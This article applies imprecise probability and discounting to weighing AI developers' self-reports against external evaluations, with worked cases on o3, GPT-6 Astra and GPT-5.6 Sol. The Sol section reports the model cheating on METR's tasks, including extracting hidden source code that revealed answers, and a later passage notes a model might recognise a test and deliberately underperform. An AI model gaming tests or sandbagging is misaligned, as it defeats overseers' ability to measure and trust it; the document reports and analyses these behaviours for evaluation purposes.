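# Weighing AI developers' self-reports against external evaluations with imprecise probabilities

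## The problem of the unreliable report, and the concepts needed to treat it

Imprecise probability is a branch of probability theory in which a person can express an opinion about a claim as a range of probabilities when the evidence does not support a single number. One use is handling reports from sources of doubtful reliability. In the standard technique, called discounting, the recipient mixes the report with a state of complete ignorance, giving ignorance a larger share the less reliable the source is.

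Evidence about artificial intelligence (AI) systems often needs this kind of treatment. Developers publish self-reports, which are their own statements and measurements about their systems. Other bodies publish external evaluations, which are independent measurements or judgements of the same systems. Suppose a developer declares a new model safe, or capable of some kind of work, and an outsider has tested part of that claim. A forecaster, or a regulator deciding whether to approve the model's release, then has to judge how likely the claim is to be true.

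Developers know things about their systems that outsiders do not, but they also have the most to gain from their own reports. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, found that only developers can report with authority on the origin of their training data, their costs and their infrastructure. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a paper on evaluation by independent experts, argues that AI companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products, for the same reasons that companies cannot audit their own accounts. However careful the work, the evaluator and the evaluated are the same entity. This is a respectable argument for ignoring self-reports altogether, but a forecaster who did so would lose the developer's knowledge. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many safety-relevant details are legitimately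 confidential, but also think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". Discounting lets a forecaster use a self-report without taking it at face value. The forecaster chooses a reliability weight, r, from 0 to 1, which sets how much of the report to keep.

In an invented example, let S be the claim that a model is below a stated danger threshold, a level of hazardous capability defined in advance. The developer gives S a probability of 0.95, and an external evaluator gives it a probability between 0.60 and 0.80. The forecaster assigns a reliability weight of 0.6 to the developer and 0.9 to the evaluator.

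Outsiders would find the developer's 0.95 hard to check. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, called safety cases, and describes how third parties have trouble with a developer's probabilities when these rest on subjective judgement or undisclosed reasoning. The evaluator is more open about the limits of its estimate. It rules out values below 0.60 and above 0.80 and does not choose among the rest.

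### Self-reports and external evaluations in 2026

Developers report on their systems in technical reports, model cards and system cards (documents that accompany a release and give test results), blog posts and press releases. Reuel and colleagues collected 186 such reports from the time of release and 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came entirely from developers, and 20 were by developers who reported on both their own models and other companies' models. The third-party material was mostly research papers and leaderboards (public rankings of models by test score).

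They studied reporting on social impact, such as bias, privacy and environmental harm, and found that the developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, while the outsiders' was broader and more rigorous. They left out evaluations that developers and outsiders carry out together, because these mostly concern other matters, such as biosecurity. The omitted evaluations are the closest to a claim like S. They include reports by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by METR and Apollo Research, two independent organisations that test advanced models.

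Some evaluations are joint work between a developer and an outside party, which blurs the line between self-reports and external evaluations. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for presenting published test scores, therefore labels a score's origin as first-party, third-party or collaborative. It also flags any score for which every record comes from the developer. A collaborative score is less independent of the developer than a third-party score is. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessment. Most third-party assessments have no such access and rely on public information and publicly accessible products.

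Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides. The auditor can rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026, they placed the best current practice at level 1 and judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. An external evaluation can therefore repeat a developer's errors or omissions as well as add its own mistakes, which is a reason to give the evaluator in the example a weight of 0.9 rather than 1.

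### Credences and credal sets

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lyon (2015) illustrates the idea and its limits in *Vague Credence* with an urn of 100 balls. Thirty are black, and the other seventy are red or blue in an unknown proportion. The credence that a randomly drawn ball is black should plainly be 0.3. For blue, the evidence only rules out values above 0.7. Some philosophers conclude that a person may pick any number from 0 to 0.7. Others consider such a pick arbitrary and hold that the opinion should include every value the evidence allows.

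A credal set expresses the second view mathematically. It is a set of probability functions, each of which assigns consistent probabilities to all the claims in question. For the urn, every function in the set gives black 0.3, but the functions differ in how they divide the remaining 0.7 between red and blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members together represent one person's beliefs. One member gives blue 0.1 and red 0.6, and another gives blue 0.5 and red 0.2.

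The lower probability of a claim is the smallest value that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Blue has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 0.7. For black the two coincide at 0.3. The bounds on a claim also fix the bounds on its denial:

upper probability of A = 1 − lower probability of not-A

The evaluator who assigns S the interval 0.60 to 0.80 therefore assigns 0.20 to 0.40 to the claim that the model has reached the threshold.

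The bounds can be interpreted as betting prices. A ticket pays 1 if S is true and 0 otherwise. The lower probability is the highest price at which a risk-neutral person would buy the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which they would sell it. The evaluator would buy at 0.60 or less, sell at 0.80 or more, and decline to trade in between. The developer, if sincere, has a single price of 0.95 for buying and selling.

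An interval can carry less information than the credal set behind it. Red and blue both have the interval 0 to 0.7, but the intervals alone do not show that the two probabilities always add up to 0.7. For a single yes-or-no claim such as S, the probability of S determines the probability of its denial, so the interval describes the whole set as long as the set has no gaps. Authors usually rule out gaps by requiring the set to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Lyon assumes convexity for simplicity and notes that it has long been debated.

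### Even odds and ignorance

If a coin is known to be fair and has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, the credence in heads on the next toss should be 0.5. If a second coin has an unknown bias and has never been tossed, nothing favours heads over tails, so symmetry suggests 0.5 again. A single number makes the two opinions look the same, although only the first is supported by a record of tosses.

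Credal sets distinguish the two opinions. For the fair coin, every probability function in the set gives heads 0.5. For the other coin, the set is the vacuous prior, which contains every probability function, so heads has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1, as does every other open claim. A person whose credence in heads is 0.5 must find at least one side of any bet on the coin acceptable, but a person with the vacuous prior would pay nothing for a ticket on heads and would not sell one for less than its full prize.

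Defenders of single probabilities can reply that their theory does represent the difference, in how much new evidence changes the forecast. One more head barely changes the forecast for a coin already tossed a hundred times, but a head changes it considerably for an untested coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants this but answers that it does not explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the fair coin. Elkin (2017), in *Imprecise Probability in Epistemology*, defends sets of probabilities as the model of complete ignorance, though he finds shortcomings in how they handle learning from evidence.

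The width of the interval measures how much an opinion leaves open. It equals 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities of a claim and its denial. The width is 0 for the fair coin and 1 for the coin of unknown bias. It is 1 − (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.20 for the evaluator and 0 for the developer's 0.95, however much or little testing supports that figure. The width does not measure the amount of evidence, since two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other about a coin's bias may leave a wide interval despite plenty of testimony.

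### Mass functions

Dempster-Shafer theory, a related approach, describes the same opinions with mass functions. A mass function divides one unit of belief among sets of possibilities, with nothing on the empty set. For a yes-or-no claim, the mass can go on "yes", on "no", or on "either", the set that contains both answers. Mass on "either" expresses ignorance, since it supports neither answer over the other. *Reasoning with random sets* (Cuzzolin, 2024) gives the rules for recovering the bounds. The lower probability of a set of answers is the total mass on the sets wholly inside it, and the upper probability is the total mass on the sets overlapping it. The evaluator's interval of 0.60 to 0.80 corresponds to a mass of 0.6 on "yes", 0.2 on "no" and 0.2 on "either". The lower probability of "yes" is then 0.6, and the upper probability is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8.

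| Opinion, before any discounting | Lower probability | Upper probability | Mass on "yes" | Mass on "no" | Mass on "either" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, coin known to be fair | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Heads, coin of unknown bias | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S, according to the developer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| S, according to the evaluator | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

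*Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence* (Shafer, 2013) gives an example of how doubt about a source becomes mass on "either". The narrator knows from experience that an acquaintance, Fred, speaks truthfully 80% of the time and carelessly, without regard for whether his words are true, the other 20%. Fred announces that the streets outside are slippery. They are slippery if he is being truthful, but if he is being careless, his announcement gives no information about them. The narrator puts a mass of 0.8 on "slippery" and 0.2 on "either", so the interval for "slippery" is 0.8 to 1. "Not slippery" gets no mass because doubt about Fred is not evidence that the streets aren't slippery.

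A conventional Bayesian calculation from the same 80% also needs a prior probability that the streets are slippery and the chance that a careless remark by Fred happens to be true. Shafer prefers the Bayesian answer when good evidence supports both numbers, because it then takes more into account. When they are little more than guesses, he finds the argument without them more convincing. He thinks the second number is more likely to lack good evidence. The corresponding number in the running example would be the probability that the developer's claim is correct even though its report is unreliable, and a forecaster may have very little to base that on. Unlike Fred, who makes a flat assertion, the developer reports a probability.

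### Origins and present uses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* traces the idea that some opinions have no exact numerical strength to John Maynard Keynes, who argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared. From 1974 the philosopher Isaac Levi developed a theory of indeterminate probabilities, and he coined the term "credal set". Levi distinguished between a person who has an exact credence but cannot state it precisely and a person who clearly judges that the evidence warrants no exact credence. He was interested in the second case.

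Dempster-Shafer theory arose separately, beginning with Arthur Dempster's 1967 work on upper and lower probabilities. Glenn Shafer extended it in 1976 in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, which centres on a rule for combining separate bodies of evidence. The theory fits inside the framework of credal sets because the lower probabilities that come from any mass function are also the lower bounds of some set of probability functions. Cuzzolin reports that Dempster and Shafer themselves lamented the continuing disagreement about how to interpret the theory, and considered it an open question how to decide whether two bodies of evidence are independent.

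The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* describes the history of the betting interpretation. Bruno de Finetti derived ordinary probabilities from the assumption that a person who will not buy a bet at some price must be willing to sell it at that price. In 1961 C.A.B. Smith questioned this assumption and let the buying and selling prices differ. Peter Walley built a full theory of statistics on this basis in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), the book most responsible for the field's name.

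Discounting is also an established tool. *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* (2013), for instance, discusses it as a way to reflect doubt about experts whose reports conflict. No published work appears to have applied discounting towards ignorance to AI developers' reports, so this use is derived from established tools but has no track record of its own.

Several recent papers use the same mathematics on related problems. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, list Dempster-Shafer theory among the acceptable ways to express how far the evidence supports a decision to deploy or fund an AI system, and leave the choice of method to each organisation. *CRiDiT* (2026) uses the theory to merge technical measurements into a trust score while a system is running. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*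 (2026) uses subjective logic, which describes an opinion by belief, disbelief and uncertainty, with the uncertainty shrinking as observations accumulate.

Regulators could also try to change what developers do instead of correcting for what they say. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies licensing rules that would lead non-compliant providers to stay out of the market and compliant ones to enter. It proves that such a rule exists only if the distributions of test results that violate the requirement form a credal set in the mathematical sense, meaning a closed and convex set. Otherwise a provider with two non-compliant models could pass by switching between them at random. This credal set describes the behaviour a regulator wants to exclude, whereas the one used in discounting describes what a forecaster believes after hearing a report.

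## Turning a report and an evaluation into probabilities of the same claim

A forecaster can weigh a developer's report against an external evaluation only if both concern the same claim, and often they don't. Two different scores can both be correct if, for example, the developer reports results for an early version of a model run with a very large computing budget, while an outsider tests the released version with a smaller budget.

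A reliability weight is the wrong way to account for such differences in settings. A forecaster who lowers it because the settings differed penalises a source that may have been accurate, and carries the penalty over to later reports where the settings match. Discounting also widens the interval in both directions, even when the forecaster knows which way to correct. Extra computing, for example, usually raises a score.

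It is better to state the claim in enough detail that the facts alone decide whether it is true. "The model is below the danger threshold" is too vague. In the running example, a fuller version of S might read: "The released version of the model, with any software tools available on its release date and up to 1,000 dollars of computing per task, would complete fewer than half of hacking tasks of a stated kind without breaking the rules of the tasks." This version specifies the model version, tools, budget, type of task, scoring rule and threshold. Changing any of them produces a different claim, which may have a very different probability.

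### o3 on FrontierMath

The research institute Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of original and very difficult mathematics problems. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced a model called o3 in a livestream (Willison, 2024, *Live blog*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's senior vice president of research, said that every existing system scored below 2% on FrontierMath. According to the transcript in Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, he added that o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test time settings", meaning that the model uses a great deal of computing to work on its answers. The problem set was the version of 26 November 2024, according to an announcement thread quoted in *o3 oh my*.

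OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI published its own result on 18 April, and the released model scored only about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

Chance is an unlikely explanation. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, is roughly

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of problems. It comes to 3.2 percentage points for 25% on 180 problems and 1.8 points for 10% on 290 problems, the sizes of the two problem sets. The gap of 15 points is about four times the combined standard error.

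Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a page documenting the benchmark, gives three other explanations. OpenAI may have allowed more computing, and it may have used a more powerful scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The two tests also used different problems, with OpenAI using the 180 in the November set and Epoch AI using 290 from a February 2025 set. Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's test and could not say how much each factor contributed.

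The model had also changed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model from the December preview, tuned for chat and products, and that users of the released model could not get the preview's level of computing. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of reasoning tests, had tested both versions on its ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. The preview scored 76% with a limited computing budget and 88% with a much larger one. The released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort.

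ARC Prize reported all four scores, so exaggeration by the developer cannot explain that drop. The drop also makes it plausible that the change of model and budget caused much of the FrontierMath gap. But part of the drop may be specific to ARC-AGI-1, because OpenAI said that the preview's training had included 75% of that dataset, while the released model had no direct training on it.

The two FrontierMath claims do not conflict when written out in full. The first is that a preview of o3, using a lot of computing power, solved over a quarter of the November problems. The second is that the released o3 solved about a tenth of the February problems in Epoch AI's setup. Someone deciding whether to use the released model needed the second claim.

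Some reasons to doubt the source remain after this correction, and these do belong in the reliability weight. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and has the solutions to all except a holdout set of 50. Having the solutions does not show that OpenAI misused them, but an outsider cannot easily rule out misuse.

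A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so FrontierMath scores from before and after the update are scores on different tests.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, OpenAI announced its model GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a system must work out without instructions. ARC Prize ran two tests and published both results, 99.9% and 62.7%, together in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

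The scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

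Astra's effort setting, which controls how much it reasons before acting, affected its score far less than the harness did. Its best Standard score, 62.7%, came at maximum effort. In the Provider Adapter, it scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 96.7% with the setting at "none". The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that 96.7% is still 34 points above the best Standard result. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

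The same evaluator produced both numbers, so the gap between them isn't evidence about the reliability of OpenAI or ARC Prize. The Standard harness tests competing models on equal terms, so 62.7% is the right figure for ranking Astra among them. Danger thresholds usually concern the most a model can do, and 99.9% is more relevant to a claim of that kind because it includes the help that Astra's developer built for it.

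Mixing scores from different harnesses produces false comparisons. According to The Next Web, many reports, including its own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

An external evaluation can be imprecise even when the model, tasks and software stay fixed. METR (2026), an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol published in June, included the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human, not how long the model can run, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes. The test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's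 *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

Sol often cheated. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Its estimate for Sol depended heavily on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

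| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The top of Sol's widest interval is almost 900 times the bottom, compared with less than five times for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

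A cheating attempt doesn't show whether Sol could have completed the task within the rules. Counting it as a failure assumes that Sol could not have, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. The results under these two scoring methods are therefore rough lower and upper bounds on Sol's honest ability. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that they resemble the others, and it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

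A forecaster can represent the choice of scoring rule with a credal set that has one probability function for each rule. We can apply this to the claim that Sol's time horizon within the rules is below 40 hours, treating METR's confidence intervals as statements of probability, which is a simplification. If cheating counts as failure, the claim has a probability of about 0.975, because 40 hours is the top of the 95% interval. If METR discards the cheating attempts, the probability falls below 0.5, because the central estimate is 71 hours. If cheating counts as success, the probability is lower still. The claim's probability therefore ranges from well under 0.5 to about 0.975, and someone who quoted only the 11.3-hour figure would miss most of that range.

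Sometimes the claim determines which rule to use. Stealing the answer is not evidence that a model can do a week of engineering, but extracting hidden code is a relevant success when the claim is about breaking into software.

METR's firmer overall judgement was that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. METR's opinion therefore depends partly on OpenAI's information, so a forecaster who combines the two sources cannot treat them as fully independent. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, though METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions.

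### From a score to an interval

A score describes what happened in a test, while S is a claim about what a model can do, so a forecaster has to infer one from the other. The simplest part of this inference is accounting for missing results. When ARC Prize ran the released o3 at high effort on 100 tasks from ARC-AGI-1, the model returned answers to only 37, of which 82% were right. That is about 30 right, 7 wrong and 63 unknown. For the claim that o3 would solve a task drawn at random from the hundred, this gives a mass of 0.30 on "yes", 0.07 on "no" and 0.63 on "either", so the probability lies between 0.30 and 0.93. The 82% would be misleading on its own because ARC Prize found that the tasks o3 answered first tended to be the ones it got right. ARC Prize left these runs off its leaderboard.

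Test scores are also subject to sampling error. Epoch AI ran an open model from OpenAI on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, with various prompts and settings. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions these differences were not statistically significant. In the running example, the developer could have calculated its 0.95 from sampling error. Suppose that its model completed 42 of 100 hacking tasks. The standard error is about 4.9 percentage points, so the threshold of one half is about 1.6 standard errors above the score. With a normal approximation and no other evidence about the success rate, the probability that the true rate is below one half is about 0.95.

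That figure accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks. Epoch AI also found that changing the scaffold alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of practical programming, by up to 11% for one model and 15% for another. Repeating a test does not remove this problem. In an older case, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a claimed score of 65% on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch AI ran the model 16 times, got a mean of 55% (±3 points), and attributed the difference to evaluation settings. An interval that reflects only sampling error is therefore the narrowest a forecaster could defend.

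The tasks in a test may also differ from those in the claim. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a system that answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set. It will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but it may do much better in real situations, which are not drawn from the set. A test can also overstate ability. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes how o3-mini, an early reasoning model, did very well on FrontierMath, although the writer knew of no recent problem it could solve from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. No formula gives the size of this gap, so the forecaster has to argue for a range, and should widen the interval where the argument is weak.

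### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

A claim that a model can do something is true if at least one way of using the model works, so one genuine success proves it. A failure shows only that the methods the testers tried did not work. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but cannot set an upper bound.

Barnett and Thiergart's main illustration comes from computer security. In the original test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws called buffer overflows. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed repeated attempts. The model had not changed, so a forecaster who had treated 5% as a ceiling would have been badly wrong. They add that a model might recognise a test and deliberately perform poorly, or might learn a missing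 skill from the material it is working with. They think undiscovered abilities matter less for human misuse than for a system that acts on its own, because people can misuse only the abilities they can draw out of the model.

If METR counted Sol's cheating attempts as successes, the results would set a misleading lower bound on Sol's ability to program without cheating.

Failures are still evidence, and they are stronger evidence after an extensive search. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled many runs, including 32 by GPT-5. It found no large set of additional problems that GPT-5 would solve with another hundred attempts, and estimated that all the pooled models and scaffolds together would level off below 70%. This is a reasonable estimate of the ceiling for known methods, but it does not cover a method not yet invented, which is the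 case that worries Barnett and Thiergart.

How much a failure should count depends on how likely the tests were to expose the capability if the model had it. Call that probability d. Let p be the probability of S before testing, and assume that the tests never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, Bayes' rule gives

probability of S after testing = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

The evaluator in the running example could reach its interval by starting from even odds (p = 0.5) and judging that its tests had between a one-in-three and a three-in-four chance of exposing a dangerous model. The formula gives 0.60 for the lower value of d and 0.80 for the higher one. The developer and the evaluator are then both giving probabilities of S, but the developer has allowed only for sampling error, while the evaluator has allowed for abilities that its tests may have missed.

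The result also depends on the starting probability, p. If p were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the bottom of the interval would fall from 0.60 to 0.39. To raise the probability of S from 0.5 to 0.95, the evaluator would need to be about 95% sure that its tests would have caught a dangerous model. Few evaluators could defend that figure when a new scaffold can raise a score from 5% to 71%. A genuine demonstration of the dangerous capability would reduce the probability of S to zero, whatever the value of d.

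### A procedure for each source

The forecaster can go through the following steps separately for the developer and the evaluator.

1. Write S with its model version, tools, computing budget, tasks, scoring rule and threshold, preferably before seeing any results.
2. Note the same details for the source's test. Where they differ from S, look for a result that matches better, or estimate the direction and size of the difference.
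3. If the source states a probability or an interval for S itself, keep it as stated. If it asserts S flatly, record a probability of 1 and leave doubts about the source to the reliability weight.
4. If the source gives only a score, calculate the probability of S under each defensible assumption about missing results, cheating, sampling error, the match between test and claim, and undiscovered abilities. Record the lowest and highest results.
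5. If nothing connects the source's evidence to S, record the interval from 0 to 1.
6. List the doubts that the interval already covers, and do not lower the reliability weight for them again. The same applies when estimating that weight from matched pairs, since a difference in settings would otherwise pass for unreliability.

In the running example both sources state their opinions of S directly, so step 3 applies and the forecaster keeps their figures unchanged.

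## Discounting a report towards ignorance

The developer's 0.95 and the evaluator's 0.60 to 0.80 concern the same claim, S, so the forecaster can now weaken each figure to allow for doubts about its source. The reliability weight, r, fixes the share of the report that the forecaster keeps, and complete ignorance fills the remaining share, 1 − r. If a source gives a yes-or-no claim the interval from l to u, the discounted interval runs

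from r·l to r·u + 1 − r

At a weight of 0.6, the developer's 0.95 becomes 0.57 to 0.97, because 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 and 0.57 + 0.4 = 0.97. At a weight of 0.9, the evaluator's interval of 0.60 to 0.80 becomes 0.54 to 0.82, because 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54 and 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 = 0.82.

Authors state this rule for mass functions, credal sets or expectations, depending on the theory they work in. All three forms give the same results, but some problems are easier in one form than another.

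### Discounting a mass function

Shafer proposed the rule for mass functions in his 1976 book, and *Conservative, Proportional and Optimistic Contextual Discounting in the Belief Functions Theory* (2013) calls it classical discounting. The forecaster multiplies every mass by r and then adds 1 − r to the mass on the whole set of possibilities, which for a yes-or-no claim is "either".

| Opinion about S | Mass on "yes" | Mass on "no" | Mass on "either" | Interval for S |
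|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, as reported | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Developer, discounted at r = 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.57 to 0.97 |
| Evaluator, as reported | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| Evaluator, discounted at r = 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.54 to 0.82 |

The masses still add to 1, because the multiplication removes a total of 1 − r and the addition puts it back. *Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and contextual discounting* (2023), a paper on medical images, expresses the result as a weighted sum of the reported mass function and the vacuous mass function, which assigns all mass to the whole set.

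Discounting the developer's report doesn't move any mass to "no". The mass on "no" falls from 0.05 to 0.03, because the forecaster discounts the developer's slight doubt about its own model along with its confidence. *Credibility Discounting in the Theory of Approximate Reasoning* (Yager, 1990) makes the same point as Shafer's example of Fred, that a report from a source with no credibility gives no information, so it is not evidence for the opposite.

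*Discounting and Combination Operations in Evidential Reasoning* (Guan and Bell, 1993) proves that the interval formula follows from the rule for masses. The lower probability of a claim is the total mass on the sets inside it. Unless the claim is logically certain, those sets don't include the whole set, so discounting multiplies each of their masses by r and the lower probability becomes r·l. The upper probability is 1 minus the lower probability of the claim's denial. Discounting changes the denial's lower probability from 1 − u to r(1 − u), so the upper probability becomes 1 − r(1 − u), which equals r·u + 1 − r. The formula does not apply to logically certain or impossible claims. For example, "S is either true or false" keeps its probability of 1 however unreliable the source is.

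### Discounting a credal set or an expectation

With a credal set, the forecaster takes any member p of the source's set and any probability function q at all, and forms the mixture

r·p + (1 − r)·q

The discounted credal set contains every mixture of this kind. The function q applies if the report is worth nothing, in which case the forecaster has no grounds for excluding any q. The lowest probability for S is r·l, which combines the source's lowest probability, l, with a q that gives S a probability of 0. The highest is r·u + 1 − r, which combines the source's highest probability, u, with a q that gives S a probability of 1.

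A third version works with expectations, meaning averages weighted by probability. The discounted lower expectation of a quantity is

r × (reported lower expectation) + (1 − r) × (lowest possible value)

and the upper expectation has the same form with "upper" and "highest" in place of "lower" and "lowest". If the quantity is a ticket that pays 1 when S is true and 0 otherwise, its expectation is the probability of S and its lowest and highest values are 0 and 1. Substituting them gives r·l and r·u + 1 − r again.

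Walley called this version the linear-vacuous mixture, and other authors call it the ε-contamination model, as *Generalising the Pari-Mutuel Model* notes. Both names usually apply when the report is a single probability function. *Nearly-Linear Uncertainty Measures* (Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig, 2019) places the model in a larger family whose members all multiply a given probability by a constant, add another constant, and limit the result to the range from 0 to 1. For the lower probabilities in discounting, the multiplier is r and the added constant is 0.

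The credal-set and expectation versions agree for quantities as well as for yes-or-no claims. The expectation of a mixture is r times the expectation under p plus (1 − r) times the expectation under q, and the forecaster can choose p and q separately. The lowest expectation is therefore r times the source's lowest expectation plus (1 − r) times the worst value, since q can put all its probability on that value. More generally, *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* explains that consistent lower expectations carry the same information as closed, convex credal sets.

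The mass version also gives this result. To find the lowest expectation that a mass function allows, the forecaster assigns each mass to the worst possibility in its set. Discounting multiplies the old masses by r and adds 1 − r to the set of all possibilities, so the added mass goes to the worst possibility overall. This version covers fewer reports than the others, because some credal sets over three or more possibilities do not correspond to any mass function. For a yes-or-no claim, however, the interval from l to u always corresponds to masses of l on "yes", 1 − u on "no" and u − l on "either".

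With more than two possibilities, weakening the whole credal set can also give a different result from weakening only the lower probabilities of separate claims. *Distortions of imprecise probabilities* (Nieto-Barba, Montes and Miranda, 2024) compares the two procedures for a different way of widening an opinion, which subtracts a fixed amount from each lower probability. The procedures always give the same probabilities for claims, but they can give different expectations, and weakening the whole set then gives the more informative answer. A forecaster interested in a quantity should therefore discount the source's expectation directly instead of rebuilding it from discounted probabilities.

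The notation is a common source of error because different sources use the same letter for opposite quantities. Guan and Bell use α for the share of a report that they discard, while *Evidence combination for a large number of sources* (2017) uses it for the share that is kept. Similarly, ε is the share that ignorance replaces in *Linear Vacuous Mixtures*, from the documentation of the improb software library, but the share kept in *Generalising the Pari-Mutuel Model*. A reader who mistook the developer's weight of 0.6 for a discount rate would get an interval of 0.38 to 0.98 instead of 0.57 to 0.97.

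### How the interval changes with the weight

| Weight r | Developer's 0.95 becomes | Width | Evaluator's 0.60 to 0.80 becomes | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.855 to 0.955 | 0.10 | 0.54 to 0.82 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 to 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.36 to 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.285 to 0.985 | 0.70 | 0.18 to 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |

At r = 1 the forecaster adopts the report unchanged, and at r = 0 only the vacuous prior remains. In between, a report of width w becomes an interval of width

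1 − r(1 − w)

so the width grows steadily as r falls. For an exact report (w = 0), the new width is simply 1 − r.

The two ends rarely move by the same amount. The developer's lower end falls by 0.38, while its upper end rises by only 0.02, because 0.95 is already close to 1. For improbable outcomes, the upper end moves more. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024), a paper on machine learning, gives an example in which an outcome's probability ranges from 0.10 to 0.40 across four estimated distributions. After ε-contamination, with a separate ε for each distribution, the lower bound falls to 0.09 and the upper bound rises to 0.58.

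Doubt about the developer raises the upper probability of S to 0.97, above the developer's own 0.95, because the developer's 5% chance that the model has reached the threshold is also open to doubt. If the report is worthless, then for all the forecaster knows, the model might be certain to fall below the threshold.

The discounted interval always contains the original one, so discounting never rules out what the source reported. A forecaster who is confident that a developer overstates safety should therefore adjust the figure first, then discount it for the remaining doubt. Another option is contextual discounting, an extension of Shafer's rule that lets the forecaster treat a source as more reliable about some answers than others.

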